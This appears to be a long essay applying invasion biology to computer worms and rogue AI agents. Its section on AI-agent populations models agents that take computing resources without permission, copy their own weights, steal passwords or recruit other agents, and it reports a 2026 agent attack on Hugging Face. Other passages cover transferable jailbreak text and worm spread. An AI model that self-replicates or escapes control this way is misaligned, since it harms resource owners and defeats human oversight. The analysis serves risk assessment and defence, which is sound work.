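Large numbers do not make up for an unsuitable location. Duncan (2016), in *How propagule size and environmental suitability jointly determine establishment success*, studied dung beetles that Australia's national science agency released between 1969 and 1984 to clear cattle dung from pastures. He chose two of the 43 imported species to illustrate different patterns. The agency released one of them, *Onthophagus gazella*, 293 times, in groups of 53 to 7,380 beetles, and 223 of the groups established populations. Group size made almost no difference. Success depended on the average temperature in the wettest three months of the year. All 37 groups released where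 it was below 15°C failed, and all 172 released where it was above 25°C succeeded.

The second species, *Onitis alexis*, established populations in 46 of 98 attempts, and group size mattered a good deal. The beetle could have established at any of the sites, though nearly all were poor for it. Duncan estimated that a single founder had, on average, a 0.19% chance of leaving a surviving line. If that chance had been the same at every site, then under the basic formula a group of 60 beetles would have had an 11% chance of success and a group of 2,000 a 98% chance.

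Duncan argues that whether niche fit or numbers appear to matter more in a study depends on which sites and group sizes it includes. Someone who studied only the first beetle would conclude that niche fit decides everything, and someone who studied only the second might conclude that numbers do. When all the groups are tiny, most die out even in good places, so differences between places hardly show. Very large groups may succeed nearly everywhere, which also hides those differences.

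Extra arrivals also bring diminishing returns. Vedder, Leidinger and Sarmento Cabral (2021), in *Propagule pressure and an invasion syndrome determine invasion success*, simulated plants arriving on an island for 1,000 years. With ten arrivals a year, almost four times as many species spread beyond their point of entry as with one a year. The increase would have been nearly tenfold if each arrival had a small, independent chance of success. Raising the number to 100 a year did not increase invasions further, probably because earlier arrivals had taken the available openings. The successful species were also better adapted to the island's conditions than those that failed to spread, so traits and numbers both mattered.

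### Demographic chance and the Allee effect

Small populations can die out through bad luck even in places that suit them. Suppose a microbe has a 60% chance of dividing in two and a 40% chance of dying before it can. On average, the population grows by 20% each generation. But a line that starts from one microbe has a two-in-three chance of dying out, because a few early deaths are enough to end it. With ten founders, the chance that all ten lines die out is less than 2%. Ecologists call this kind of luck demographic stochasticity.

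In the basic formula, p is the chance that one founder's line survives, which in this example is one in three. If the microbe had only a 45% chance of dividing, the average population would shrink, every line would eventually die out, and p would be zero. More founders would then delay extinction but not prevent it. In this simple case, adding founders can make up for bad luck only if the population grows on average.

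Conditions also vary from year to year, and a bad year affects every individual at once. According to the review *Role of Propagule Pressure in Biological Invasions*, larger releases mainly protect against demographic chance, while more frequent releases mainly protect against this environmental chance. Suppose each arrival has a 2% chance of success in good years and none in bad years, and half the years are bad. If 300 individuals arrive in a single year, their chance of success is about 50%, because it depends almost entirely on whether that year is good. If they arrive in ten groups of 30 in different years, it is about 92%. Repeated attempts are therefore especially useful to an invader whose openings come and go. In software, an opening might last from the discovery of a flaw until the computer's owner installs the fix.

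Splitting a release into small groups can backfire if the species has an Allee effect. The effect is named after the ecologist Warder Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish in water containing toxic silver survived longer in a group than alone. *Estimating Allee Dynamics before They Can Be Observed*, a study of polar bears, distinguishes strong Allee effects from weak ones. A strong effect makes a population shrink if it is below a critical size, called the Allee threshold, while a weak effect only slows a small population's growth.

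The National Academies chapter includes a version of the basic formula that allows for this:

$$P = 1-e^{-\alpha N^{c}}$$

When c is 1, this formula is the earlier one in another form, and α is nearly equal to p if p is small. When c is greater than 1, each individual's chance improves as the group grows. The table compares two imaginary species with the same chance of success in a group of 100.

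| Individuals released together | No Allee effect (c = 1, α = 0.01) | Allee effect (c = 2, α = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 300 | 95% | More than 99.9% |

For the species with the Allee effect, group size matters more than individual quality. Doubling α would raise ten individuals' chance of success from 1% to 2%, while doubling the size of the group would raise it to about 4%. Splitting 300 individuals into ten separate groups would cut their overall chance from near certainty to about 59%, even if every year were good.

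Allee effects can come from the surroundings as well as from the species. The National Academies chapter describes a model, based on laboratory experiments, in which water fleas showed the pattern of an Allee effect only when midge larvae hunted them. A larva needs time to handle each flea it catches, so in a large group each flea is safer. A security team that can investigate only a limited number of alerts a day might have a similar effect on hostile software.

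A critical size also helps defenders. *Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?* considers whether people could push an invader below its threshold so that the remaining animals die out without further hunting. But there is little field evidence for Allee effects. *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth* calls them "exceedingly poorly documented", mainly because organisms are hard to find when they are scarce.

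The experiments that Cassey and colleagues combined do not point to a large Allee effect either. In those experiments, the odds of success rose 11-fold when the number of founders rose tenfold. In the table, the odds rise about 16-fold from groups of 10 to groups of 100 without an Allee effect, and about 170-fold with one. This is only weak evidence against an Allee effect, because differences between populations or sites flatten the curve and can hide one.

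### A model of AI-agent populations

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, asked whether groups of AI agents could have a critical size of this kind. They considered agents that gain access to computing resources without permission and use those resources to run more agents. An agent belongs to the population only if it is running and can help add others, so a stolen copy of a model that nobody has started does not count. Agents might add members by using stolen passwords, by installing an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), by copying their own parameters to another computer, or by recruiting agents that are already running, as OpenAI's agents did in their 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The population loses members when agents use up their budgets, lose access or get shut down.

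In the simplest version of the model, each agent works alone. During one round of attempts, which lasts for a time τ, each agent has a chance q of succeeding. A success adds κ agents on average, and a fraction μ of the existing agents is lost. The population, N, then changes at this rate:

$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt} = N(\kappa q-\mu)$$

The population grows only if q, each agent's success rate per round, is greater than μ/κ, where μ is the fraction of agents that disappear each round and κ is the number of agents each success adds. If 40% of agents disappear each round and each success adds two, q has to exceed 0.2. If q is only 0.1, a population of 100 gains 20 agents and loses 40, while a population of 1,000 gains 200 and loses 400. Both shrink by 20%, so there is no critical size above which a population starts to grow. Growth depends on whether each agent succeeds often enough in that environment.

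In the second version, the agents share their discoveries and make one joint attempt per round. The chance of success, p(N), now depends on how many agents take part, and a success adds κ agents for every agent in the population. For the population to grow, p(N) must exceed μ/κ.

To work out how p(N) rises with numbers, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions, such as finding a weakness, gaining access and checking that the new agent runs. Each further step multiplies the number of paths to explore, so a deeper search quickly becomes expensive. They assume that each small increase in depth solves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved. They also assume that the useful work the group does is proportional to its size. It follows that the group's chance of failing is

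$$1-p(N)=(1-p_0)\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here p₀ is the success rate measured in a group of N₀ agents. The exponent β, which Crawley and Tanaka call the collaboration gain, determines how quickly the failure rate falls as the group grows. If β is 0.035, doubling the group removes about 2.4% of failures.

The critical population, N*, is the one at which p(N) equals μ/κ, the success rate needed for growth:

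$$N^{*}=N_0\left(\frac{1-p_0}{1-\mu/\kappa}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In Crawley and Tanaka's main example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 0.10. Growth requires a rate of 0.20, and the collaboration gain is 0.035. The ratio of the two failure rates is 0.90/0.80, or 1.125. Raising it to the power 1/0.035, which is about 28.6, gives 28.9, and multiplying by 16 gives a critical population of about 463. The laboratory would therefore see a population that was bound to shrink, even though 500 copies of the same agent could grow.

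If the 16 agents started with a success rate of 0.15 instead of 0.10, the critical population would fall to about 90. In this model, as in the basic formula, better agents can substitute for more agents, but the number of agents that a given improvement replaces is very different.

| Success rate of 16 agents | Critical population |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | About 2,170 |
| 0.10 | About 463 |
| 0.15 | About 90 |
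| 0.20 | 16 |

Adding agents is a poor substitute for raising each agent's success rate here. If the 16 agents had a combined 10% chance of opening one shared door and their attempts were independent, the basic formula would give 34 agents a 20% chance. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a 20% chance requires 463 agents, because the cases that defeat 16 agents require a much deeper search. With 10,000 agents, the chance would be 28%, and reaching 50% would take more than 300 million.

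In the table, p₀ is the success rate at one kind of task against one set of defences, so the table by itself is not evidence for the importance of general intelligence. p₀ could rise from 0.10 to 0.15 because the agents became more capable in general, because they had more practice at breaking into that kind of system, or because someone neglected the defences. The environment also affects μ/κ. If defenders removed 50% of agents each round instead of 40%, growth would need a success rate of 0.25, and the critical population would rise from 463 to about 2,930.

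### Testing the assumptions

Crawley and Tanaka keep κ constant, so the population never runs out of computers to take over or passwords to steal. If easy targets became scarce, each success would add fewer agents, and the population would need a higher success rate to keep growing. Suppose that by the time the population reached 1,000 agents, each success added 1.5 agents per member instead of two. Growth would require a success rate of about 0.27, but the population's rate would be 0.22, so it would shrink even though it was more than twice the original critical size.

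Crawley and Tanaka also assume that a success adds agents in proportion to the size of the group. This is reasonable if the group finds a flaw that every member can use on a different computer, but less so if it breaks into one account with room for 50 agents. At a success rate of 0.20, a population of 500 would gain an average of ten agents per round from such accounts and lose 200. To keep growing, a population would need discoveries it could reuse.

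The loss rate could rise or fall as the population grows, rather than staying constant as the model assumes. A large population is easier to notice, and defenders who understand one agent may be able to stop many others that work the same way. Crawley and Tanaka suggest extending the model to let the loss rate rise with population size. But if defenders can handle only a certain number of agents per day, the share they remove will fall as the population grows, as it did for the water fleas. That would produce a critical size even if the agents never worked together.

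The assumption about pooled work also matters, because agents may duplicate each other's efforts or spend time coordinating. Crawley and Tanaka try three alternative assumptions while keeping the other numbers from their main example.

| How useful work changes with the number of agents | Populations that grow |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the number | Above about 463 |
| More slowly than the number (as N to the power 0.72) | Above about 1,714 |
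| Levels off, on a scale of 1,500 agents | Above about 550 |
| Peaks at 1,500 agents and then falls | Between about 761 and 2,610 |

The last two results are sensitive to their assumptions. If work levels off, no population can grow unless the collaboration gain exceeds about 0.026. If work peaks and then falls, the gain has to exceed about 0.033, only slightly less than the 0.035 in the example. The upper limit of 2,610 applies only if agents cannot avoid congestion by splitting into separate teams or leaving some members idle.

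The equations also follow the average outcome, which leaves out luck, and luck matters a lot in small populations. In the earlier example, a success adds two agents per member, and the population loses 40% of its members each round. A population of 500 is just above the critical size, but its first attempt has an 80% chance of failing, which would shrink it to 300, well below the critical size. A population of 200 should shrink on average, yet it has about an 18% chance of an early success that would take it to 520. The critical size is a poor guide to what any one population will do when gains and losses per round are this large, but it becomes more reliable as they get smaller.

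The collaboration gain is the hardest number to estimate. Crawley and Tanaka estimated it from results that OpenAI published for its GPT-5.6 Sol model with one, four and 16 agents. On a test of writing working attacks for known software flaws, the gain ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. In the main example, a gain of 0.025 gives a critical population of about 1,780, while a gain of 0.069 gives about 88. On a test of difficult web searches, the gain was larger, between 0.113 and 0.328. Each estimate is based on only three group sizes, and neither test required agents to set up more agents.

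The model shows that a critical population can exist and that tests on small groups could miss it. As Crawley and Tanaka say, it does not show that current agents are near such a population. Showing that would require measuring success, additions and losses in much larger groups, so they propose increasing populations gradually in controlled settings. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on security-related tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents.

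## What makes an environment open to invasion

Duncan's dung beetle study showed that invaders cannot establish themselves in the wrong climate, even in large numbers. Climate is only one factor that determines whether a place is open to invaders.

### Invasibility and level of invasion

Catford, Vesk and colleagues (2011), in *Quantifying levels of biological invasion*, distinguish invasibility from level of invasion, the extent of invasion observed in a place. A harbour may be full of introduced species because it is easy to invade, or because ships have emptied their ballast tanks there for a century. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to apply the fixed-system test to habitats, introducing the same number of individuals of the same species into several places and comparing how many survive.

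Without such an experiment, researchers have to estimate how many individuals arrived, usually from indirect signs such as the distance to the nearest road or city. Records of failed introductions would help, but few people keep them. As a partial substitute, Catford and colleagues suggest checking whether the introduced species in a place sustain themselves or depend on new arrivals. If most introduced species in a meadow sustain themselves, while most in a nearby marsh depend on new arrivals, the meadow is probably more invasible.

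The number of infected computers in a company is its level of invasion in this sense. A bank with more infections than a bakery may have worse defences or attract far more attacks.

Musseau and colleagues sort the hypotheses about invasibility into four groups, which concern the number of arrivals, the resources a place offers, the interactions between newcomers and residents, and the residents' evolutionary history.

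### Resistance from resident species

The British ecologist Charles Elton argued in *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* (1958) that communities with many species are harder to invade. Such communities leave less light, food and space unused, and they are more likely to include a species that eats the newcomer or makes it ill. Ecologists now use the term biotic resistance for any way that resident species reduce an invader's success.

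*Meta-analysis of biotic resistance to exotic plant invasions* (Levine, Adler and Yelenik, 2004) combined earlier studies of plants. It found that competitors, plant-eating animals and a diversity of resident species all had large negative effects on newcomers, while soil fungi did not. Residents mostly limited how abundant invaders became once established, and there was little evidence that they kept invaders out completely.

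*Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions* (Sheppard, Brian and colleagues, 2026) repeats this analysis with 240 experiments. Introduced plants did an average of 0.77 standard deviations worse when they faced native species or more diverse communities. If performance follows a bell curve, a typical plant that faces resistance does worse than about 78% of plants that don't. Competition had the strongest effect, followed by above-ground damage from animals and diseases. Diversity reduced growth but did not clearly affect survival, and soil organisms again had no consistent effect.

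The evidence therefore supports biotic resistance, with some limits. Results varied greatly between experiments, and resistance was weaker in longer ones. The median experiment lasted only 28 weeks, so the average effect may overstate how well residents hold back an invader over decades. In the 62 studies that also tested native plants, residents held back native and introduced species about equally, so the effect seems to come from ordinary competition and grazing rather than a special defence against introduced species.

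### Unused resources and disturbance

Davis, Grime and Thompson (2000) proposed in *Fluctuating resources in plant communities* that a plant community becomes easier to invade whenever the amount of unused resources increases. Unused resources are the light, water and nutrients that resident plants don't take up. They can increase because supply rises, as in a wet year, or because uptake falls, as when grazing animals or a fire remove some of the plants. The table gives an example with nitrogen in an imaginary meadow.

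| State of the meadow | Supply | Uptake by residents | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Grazed | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Fertilised | 130 | 95 | 35 |
| Grazed and fertilised | 130 | 70 | 60 |

In this theory, a place's invasibility varies over time, even within a single year. An invasion happens only if seeds arrive while resources are available. The theory may explain why field studies had found so few consistent patterns. A mild drought makes a grassland harder to invade because newcomers have less water, but a severe drought can kill resident plants and leave gaps for newcomers to fill. Unlike Elton, Davis and colleagues expect no necessary link between the number of species in a community and its invasibility, since communities with few species can also use up nearly all the resources.

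Pearson, Ortega and colleagues tested these predictions in grasslands in Montana and in La Pampa, Argentina (*The fluctuating resource hypothesis explains invasibility, but not exotic advantage following disturbance*, 2018). They disturbed some one-metre-square plots, left others alone and added seeds of introduced plants. Disturbance made plots easier to invade in both countries. Montana was easier to invade than La Pampa even though it had more plant species, which goes against Elton's prediction. Plots with more available nitrogen and less native plant cover were easier to invade, as the theory predicts.

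The theory did not explain which plants gained most. In Montana plots where the researchers had added no seeds, disturbance cut native cover by more than half and increased the cover of introduced plants by more than 200%, although unused nitrogen should help any fast-growing plant, native or introduced. Pearson and colleagues suggest that the introduced species arriving in Montana included more annuals, which do well on disturbed ground. An opening may be available to any species, with the traits of those nearby determining which ones use it.

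### Enemies left behind

An introduced plant often arrives without the insects and diseases that attacked it at home. According to the enemy release hypothesis, this escape explains some of the plant's success. Heger, Jeschke and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Description*, define the hypothesis as the claim that reduced pressure from enemies in the new range "contributes to invasion success". They replaced "absence" in an earlier definition with "reduced pressure" because an invader rarely escapes all its enemies.

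Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2023), in *The great escape*, provide some of the best evidence that the escape happens. They estimated damage to 11,600 leaves from 16 plant species at five sites in Europe, where the plants are native, and seven in Australia, where people introduced them. Damage was 6.55 times as great in Europe, with an uncertainty range of about three to 14 times. All 16 species had more damage in Europe, though the difference was statistically clear for only eight.

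These measurements don't show that the escape caused the plants' success. Xirocostas and colleagues chose species that were already widespread in Australia, so they had no failed introductions for comparison. Colautti and colleagues (2004), in *Is invasion success explained by the enemy release hypothesis?*, had pointed out that all introduced species leave some enemies behind, whether or not they flourish. Losing some enemies therefore cannot by itself explain why some species succeed and others fail.

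Dickie, Allen and Waller (2025) argue in *When the novelty wears off* that more of the evidence now counts against enemy release than for it. Invasive plants often carry fewer kinds of disease than they did at home, but there is little evidence that they suffer less damage than the native plants around them. The advantage may also be short-lived. Dickie and colleagues cite an analysis in which it lasted as little as 50 years, as local enemies adapted and enemies from the plants' home range arrived. Xirocostas and colleagues found no decline over time, but they studied only 16 species and could have missed a decline.

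Enemies can even help an invader. Dickie and colleagues describe a simple model of two plants that don't compete with each other but are eaten by the same insects. The invader grows fast enough to replace what the insects eat, so the insects multiply. They then eat so much of the slower-growing native plant that its population collapses. An environment with many enemies may therefore be open to a newcomer that tolerates them better than the residents do.

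### Prey with no experience of a predator

Prey may not recognise an introduced predator as dangerous, which is known as prey naivety. *Novel predators emit novel cues* reports that introduced predators have twice the impact on native prey that native predators do, and that researchers usually attribute this to naivety. Naivety is probably not the only cause. *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* notes that introduced predators can also reach very high densities, partly because they have escaped larger predators, competitors and parasites.

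Failing to notice the predator is one form of naivety. *Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success* lists three others. Prey may recognise the predator but respond ineffectively, or respond sensibly but lose to better hunting tactics. They may also overreact, for example by hiding so long that they eat too little.

Experience with predators seems to make prey less naive about them. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* found that bandicoots, small Australian marsupials, were naive to dogs on an island but not on the mainland, where dingoes live. *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* cites cases in which prey lost the ability to recognise predators within 130 years of isolation and regained it within one generation after people reintroduced the predators.

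It is less clear how well experience of one predator prepares prey for another. The same source describes skinks that avoided black rats on an island where Pacific rats had lived for about 3,000 years, possibly because the older invader had prepared them. But the bandicoot study mentions Pacific island skinks that responded to the smell of Pacific rats but not black rats. If this second result is typical, defences people build against familiar attacks may give little protection against ones that look different.

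### The Morris and Slammer worms

Disease links these ideas to computers. Vilà, Dunn and colleagues (2021) argue in *Viewing Emerging Human Infectious Epidemics through the Lens of Invasion Biology* that the spread of a new human disease is a biological invasion, often into populations that have never been exposed to it. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) suggest in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that a pandemic without a vaccine and the spread of an unknown computer virus may have a similar structure.

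A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Early worms are a useful test of how much the environment matters because they had no general intelligence. They could not learn or plan, and at most could switch to another built-in method when one failed.

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the first internet worms on 2 November 1988. The usual estimate, that it infected about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet, is weak. Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, wrote in *The Submarine* (2005) that he was present when someone produced it by guessing the number of computers and then guessing that the worm had reached a tenth of them.

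The worm could run on only two families of computer, both running versions of the same operating system. It kept copying itself onto machines it had already infected, which slowed many of them until they were useless. The appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction put the cost of dealing with the worm at $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

The Slammer worm appeared on 25 January 2003 and infected computers running a Microsoft database program. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed its spread from the traffic it produced. The worm was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph. In the first minute, the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes it had reached more than 90% of the vulnerable computers, and it infected at least 75,000 in all. It had no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic overloaded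 networks, causing flight cancellations and cash machine failures.

A simple model of this kind of spread shows how the environment limited the worm. Suppose that each infected computer contacts s addresses per second at random, out of A possible addresses, and that V of those addresses belong to vulnerable computers. If I computers are already infected, the number grows at this rate:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = sI\,\frac{V-I}{A}$$

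Growth stops when I reaches V, because no vulnerable computers remain. A worm that made contacts twice as fast would reach this ceiling sooner but would infect the same number of computers. Reducing the number of vulnerable computers lowers the ceiling and slows the spread. If half of Slammer's targets had installed Microsoft's fix beforehand, the model implies that the early doubling time would have been 17 seconds instead of 8.5 and that the worm would have infected half as many computers.

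The Code Red worm of 2001 fits this account. Its doubling time was about 37 minutes, more than 250 times as long as Slammer's, yet it infected more computers, about 359,000, because far more had the flaw it used.

Slammer also came close to being a natural test in which the system stays fixed and the environment varies. The same program reached patched and unpatched copies of the same database software within the same few minutes. It took over the unpatched computers it contacted but not the patched ones. Microsoft had released the fix six months earlier, but many owners did not know they needed it because the vulnerable software came bundled inside other products.

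The ceiling V depended on the worm as well as the environment. It was the number of computers vulnerable to that particular worm, so a program that could exploit more kinds of flaw would have had a higher ceiling. People also fitted the worms to their targets. A researcher discovered the flaw that Slammer used, and someone wrote a program to exploit it. The two worms show that a program can spread widely without general intelligence, but not that such a program could arise without general intelligence.

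### Whether openings last

One objection to explaining invasions by openings is that openings change. Unlike a meadow, a computer network has defenders who can study an attack and alter the environment on purpose. Network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within hours. Natural openings can close too, as when prey learn to avoid a new predator. If defenders close each opening soon after someone finds it, the state of the environment at any one moment may be a poor predictor of long-term risk, and the ability to keep finding new openings would matter more.

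What counts as an opening also depends on who might use it. An undiscovered flaw in a program is useless to a worm built around a different flaw, but a skilled attacker might find it. Hui and colleagues' measure of invasibility similarly depends on which traits they consider possible for a newcomer. If those traits include a greater ability to discover flaws, which recent AI models have, a network becomes more invasible even though nothing in it has changed.

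The strength of the objection depends on how quickly defenders act, and they are often slow. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* examined flaws that the United States government lists as already used by attackers. Organisations took about 55 days to fix half of these flaws after a fix became available, and about 8% were still open after a year. Attackers typically began searching the internet for them within five days. The 2025 edition looked at flaws in devices that connect company networks to the internet, and found that organisations completely fixed only about 54% of them during the year.

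Some openings last much longer. In December 2021, programmers learned of a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to record their activity. A fix was available within days. According to *State of the Software Supply Chain* (2024), by the software company Sonatype, 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions almost three years later, so people were still creating new openings with a well-known flaw.

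These delays partly answer the objection, because they leave so many known flaws unfixed that a simple program can still spread somewhere without discovering new ones. But the figures are averages over many organisations. A power company that fixes known flaws within a day may be closed to simple programs but still open to an attacker that can find unknown ones.

### Software and AI monoculture

The more computers run the same software, the more of them share its flaws. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Bace and colleagues, 2003) called the dominance of Microsoft's products a monoculture, a farming term for a large area planted with one crop. A disease that can infect one plant in such a field can infect nearly all of them. The paper recommended more variety in software, so that no single attack could reach most of the world's computers.

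Variety makes maintenance harder, since an organisation with five operating systems has to learn to maintain all five. The organisation may also have more flaws in total, though fewer computers share each one. Variety therefore protects better against an attack that spreads to every computer than against an attacker who needs only one flaw to get in.

AI could create a monoculture of its own, because thousands of services may be built on a handful of models. A customer-service agent and a coding assistant from different companies can respond to the same misleading instruction in the same way. Using different models helps less if the models resemble each other. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed text that made open-weight models ignore their safety training, then tried it on commercial models. It worked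 on Google's PaLM 2 in 66% of cases but on Anthropic's Claude 2 in only about 2%. These models are now old, but the gap suggests some pairs of models share many more weaknesses than others.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. Two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions. With four options per question, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If this pattern extends to security, better models could each have fewer weaknesses but share more of them. However, wrong answers on a test are only indirect evidence of shared security weaknesses.

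*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a monoculture can do harm even without an attacker. In its model, two companies rank job applicants. Each company may do better by using a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own judgement, but when both use it, they can end up with worse employees overall. Neither company, acting alone, has a reason to provide the variety that would benefit both.

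An AI monoculture differs from a field of identical plants in how quickly someone can repair it. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can fix a weakness for every customer at once. When people have already downloaded an open-weight model, each user has to install the new version. Two models with the same flaw and the same number of users could therefore stay exposed for very different lengths of time.

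## Why wide spread and great harm are different things

A newcomer can spread through an open environment and still do little damage there. The goldfish now lives on every continent except Antarctica but has caused little ecological harm in most of the places it has reached. Ecologists need to measure more than how far each invader has spread to compare the harm they do.

### A formula for impact

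The usual starting point is a formula from 1999, which Pearson sets out as

$$I = R \times A \times E$$

Here I is the invader's total impact, R is its range (the area it occupies), A is its average abundance (individuals per unit area within that range), and E is the effect of one individual on a native species or on the whole community. The table compares two imaginary predators of native birds.

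| | Widespread predator | Local predator |
|---|---|---|
| Places occupied (R) | 1,000 | 10 |
| Individuals in each place (A) | 50 | 200 |
| Birds killed by each individual per year (E) | 0.01 | 1 |
| Birds killed per year in all places | 500 | 2,000 |
| Birds killed per year in each place | 0.5 | 200 |

The local predator lives in only a hundredth as many places as the widespread one but kills four times as many birds, so on average it kills 400 times as many in each place. If every place started with 300 birds that raised 100 chicks a year, the local predator would eat all the birds in its ten places within three years, while nobody would notice the widespread predator's effect.

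According to the National Academies' *Predicting Invasions of Nonindigenous Plants and Plant Pests* (2002), E is usually the hardest of the three terms to measure. Researchers can map a range and count individuals, but to find E they have to work out what would have happened to the native species without the invader. The multiplication also assumes that twice as many invaders do twice as much harm, but predators may get in each other's way or run out of prey. Ricciardi, Iacarella and colleagues warn in *Four priority areas to advance invasion science* that researchers who measure E in small plots and multiply it up to a whole landscape may underestimate harm, because they can miss effects that appear only at the larger scale, such as the loss of a species that many others depend on.

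The traits that help a plant spread widely may not make it abundant where it grows. *Decoupling the dimensions of plant invasion success reveals divergent trait syndromes* (Nunez-Mir, Bradley and Guo) compared 622 invasive plants in the United States. Plants that tolerate high elevations and dry, alkaline soils tended to have larger ranges, as did those that had been in the country longer. Local abundance was instead associated with traits that help a plant compete with its neighbours, such as height, large leaves and heavy seeds, although this pattern was not clear among woody plants alone.

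### Whether fast spreaders do more damage

In *The invasiveness of an introduced species does not predict its impact* (2007), Ricciardi and Cohen tested whether the best invaders are also the most harmful, as one might expect because a species that multiplies quickly can crowd out others. They scored each species from 0 to 7 by its worst documented effect. A species scored 0 if it had done no demonstrable harm to native species, 3 if it had caused a significant decline in one native species at one site, and 7 if it had cut the populations of at least two native species by more than 80% in several regions.

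Across 67 animals, plants and seaweeds, this rank had practically no correlation (−0.04) with how many kilometres the species spread per year. Among fish, mammals, amphibians and reptiles that people had introduced at least five times, the correlation between rank and the share of introductions that succeeded was 0.10, which was not statistically significant either. Amphibians and reptiles showed a hint of a link (0.37), but the sample was small.

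Some species with high ranks had hardly spread. An Asian clam, *Potamocorbula amurensis*, had a strong effect in San Francisco Bay, where it probably caused steep declines in the tiny animals that drift in the water. It had spread little beyond the bay despite ample opportunity. A freshwater jellyfish has colonised much of the world, as the goldfish has, but no one has found that the jellyfish has a substantial effect.

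With 67 species, a correlation near zero rules out a strong link between spread and harm but not a weak one. The data on spread and harm often came from different regions, and a species that has stayed in one bay may never have been studied. Ricciardi and Cohen counted only declines in native species, not economic costs or changes to the physical habitat.

The scale mainly measures how severe the harm is where it is worst, which is closer to A × E than to the full formula. Spread still matters to total harm, because a species with a moderate effect in a thousand lakes does more harm overall than one with the same effect in ten. But the result means that how fast a species spreads is almost no help in predicting how badly it will affect the places it reaches.

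### How many introduced species do harm

The tens rule, a rule of thumb that a tenth of established species become pests, was originally based on small groups of plants in Great Britain and Australia. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, checked it against a database of thousands of plant species worldwide. In well-studied environments, the share of established plants that did harm ranged from 7.2% to 33.8%. It averaged 17% for countries and 25% for continents, and was higher on islands than on mainlands. The tropics also had high rates, although many ecologists had expected the rich plant life there to resist invaders.

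Global counts give a lower figure. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which reviews research for governments, published a large assessment of invasions in 2023. Its factsheet, *Invasive alien species*, lists more than 37,000 established alien species, of which more than 3,500 have documented harmful effects. That is about 9.5%, close to the old rule, but the share varies widely by type of organism. According to a Guardian Nigeria report on the assessment, *Invasive alien species pose global threats to nature, economies, human health*, the harmful share is 6% for plants, 11% for microbes, 14% for vertebrates and 22% for invertebrates.

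Part of the large gap between 6% of plants worldwide and 25% on an average continent probably comes from how each team decided that a plant was harmful. IPBES required documented effects, and most introduced species have had little study. Ricciardi and colleagues say it is often uncertain whether a species does no harm or nobody has looked. Some invaders also do nothing noticeable for decades and then become destructive when the climate or the land around them changes, so an unknown number of the species that are harmless today will become pests.

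### Predicting harm from feeding rates

To predict which newcomers will be harmful, some ecologists measure E directly for predators. They put a predator in a tank with different numbers of prey and count how many it eats. The relation between the number of prey available and the number eaten is called the predator's functional response. Researchers who release insects to control pests had used this method for decades before invasion biologists took it up, as Cuthbert, Baso and colleagues describe in *Parallel concepts and future opportunities across the biological control and invasion sciences*.

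The shape of the curve matters as much as its height. In a Type II response, the predator catches a roughly constant share of the prey when prey are scarce, and a smaller share when they are plentiful, because it needs time to handle each one. If N is the number of prey, a is the rate at which the predator finds them and h is the handling time, the number eaten per day is

$$f(N)=\frac{aN}{1+ahN}$$

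In a Type III response, the predator largely ignores scarce prey or can't find them, perhaps because the few left have good hiding places. A simple version replaces aN with bN² in both the numerator and denominator. The table uses a handling time of 0.2 days, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.001, so that both predators eat the same amount when there are 100 prey.

| Prey present | Eaten per day, Type II | Eaten per day, Type III |
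|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 (3.3% of the prey) | 3.3 (3.3%) |
| 10 | 0.83 (8.3%) | 0.10 (1.0%) |
| 1 | 0.10 (9.8%) | 0.001 (0.1%) |

A test with 100 prey would make the two predators look equally dangerous. But as the prey become rare, the Type II predator takes a growing share of them and can wipe them out, while the Type III predator gives them a chance to recover. A species' E therefore depends on how many prey there are, so a single measurement of it can mislead.

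Feeding rates also don't predict how many predators there will be. Cuthbert and colleagues describe a newer measure, Relative Impact Potential, that combines the feeding rate with abundance in the wild. If an introduced shrimp eats 1.5 times as much as the native shrimp it resembles and is three times as common, its relative impact is 4.5, a larger difference than either figure alone would suggest.

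In plants, abundance may usually matter more than the effect of each individual. Pearson describes a study of many invasive grassland plants in which density seemed to explain more of the impact than the effect per plant did. Small plants can have as much impact as large ones if enough of them grow in the same space, and density varies much more between species than the effect per plant does. He suggests that predators on islands may be an exception, because each one can be so deadly to prey that have never met anything like it.

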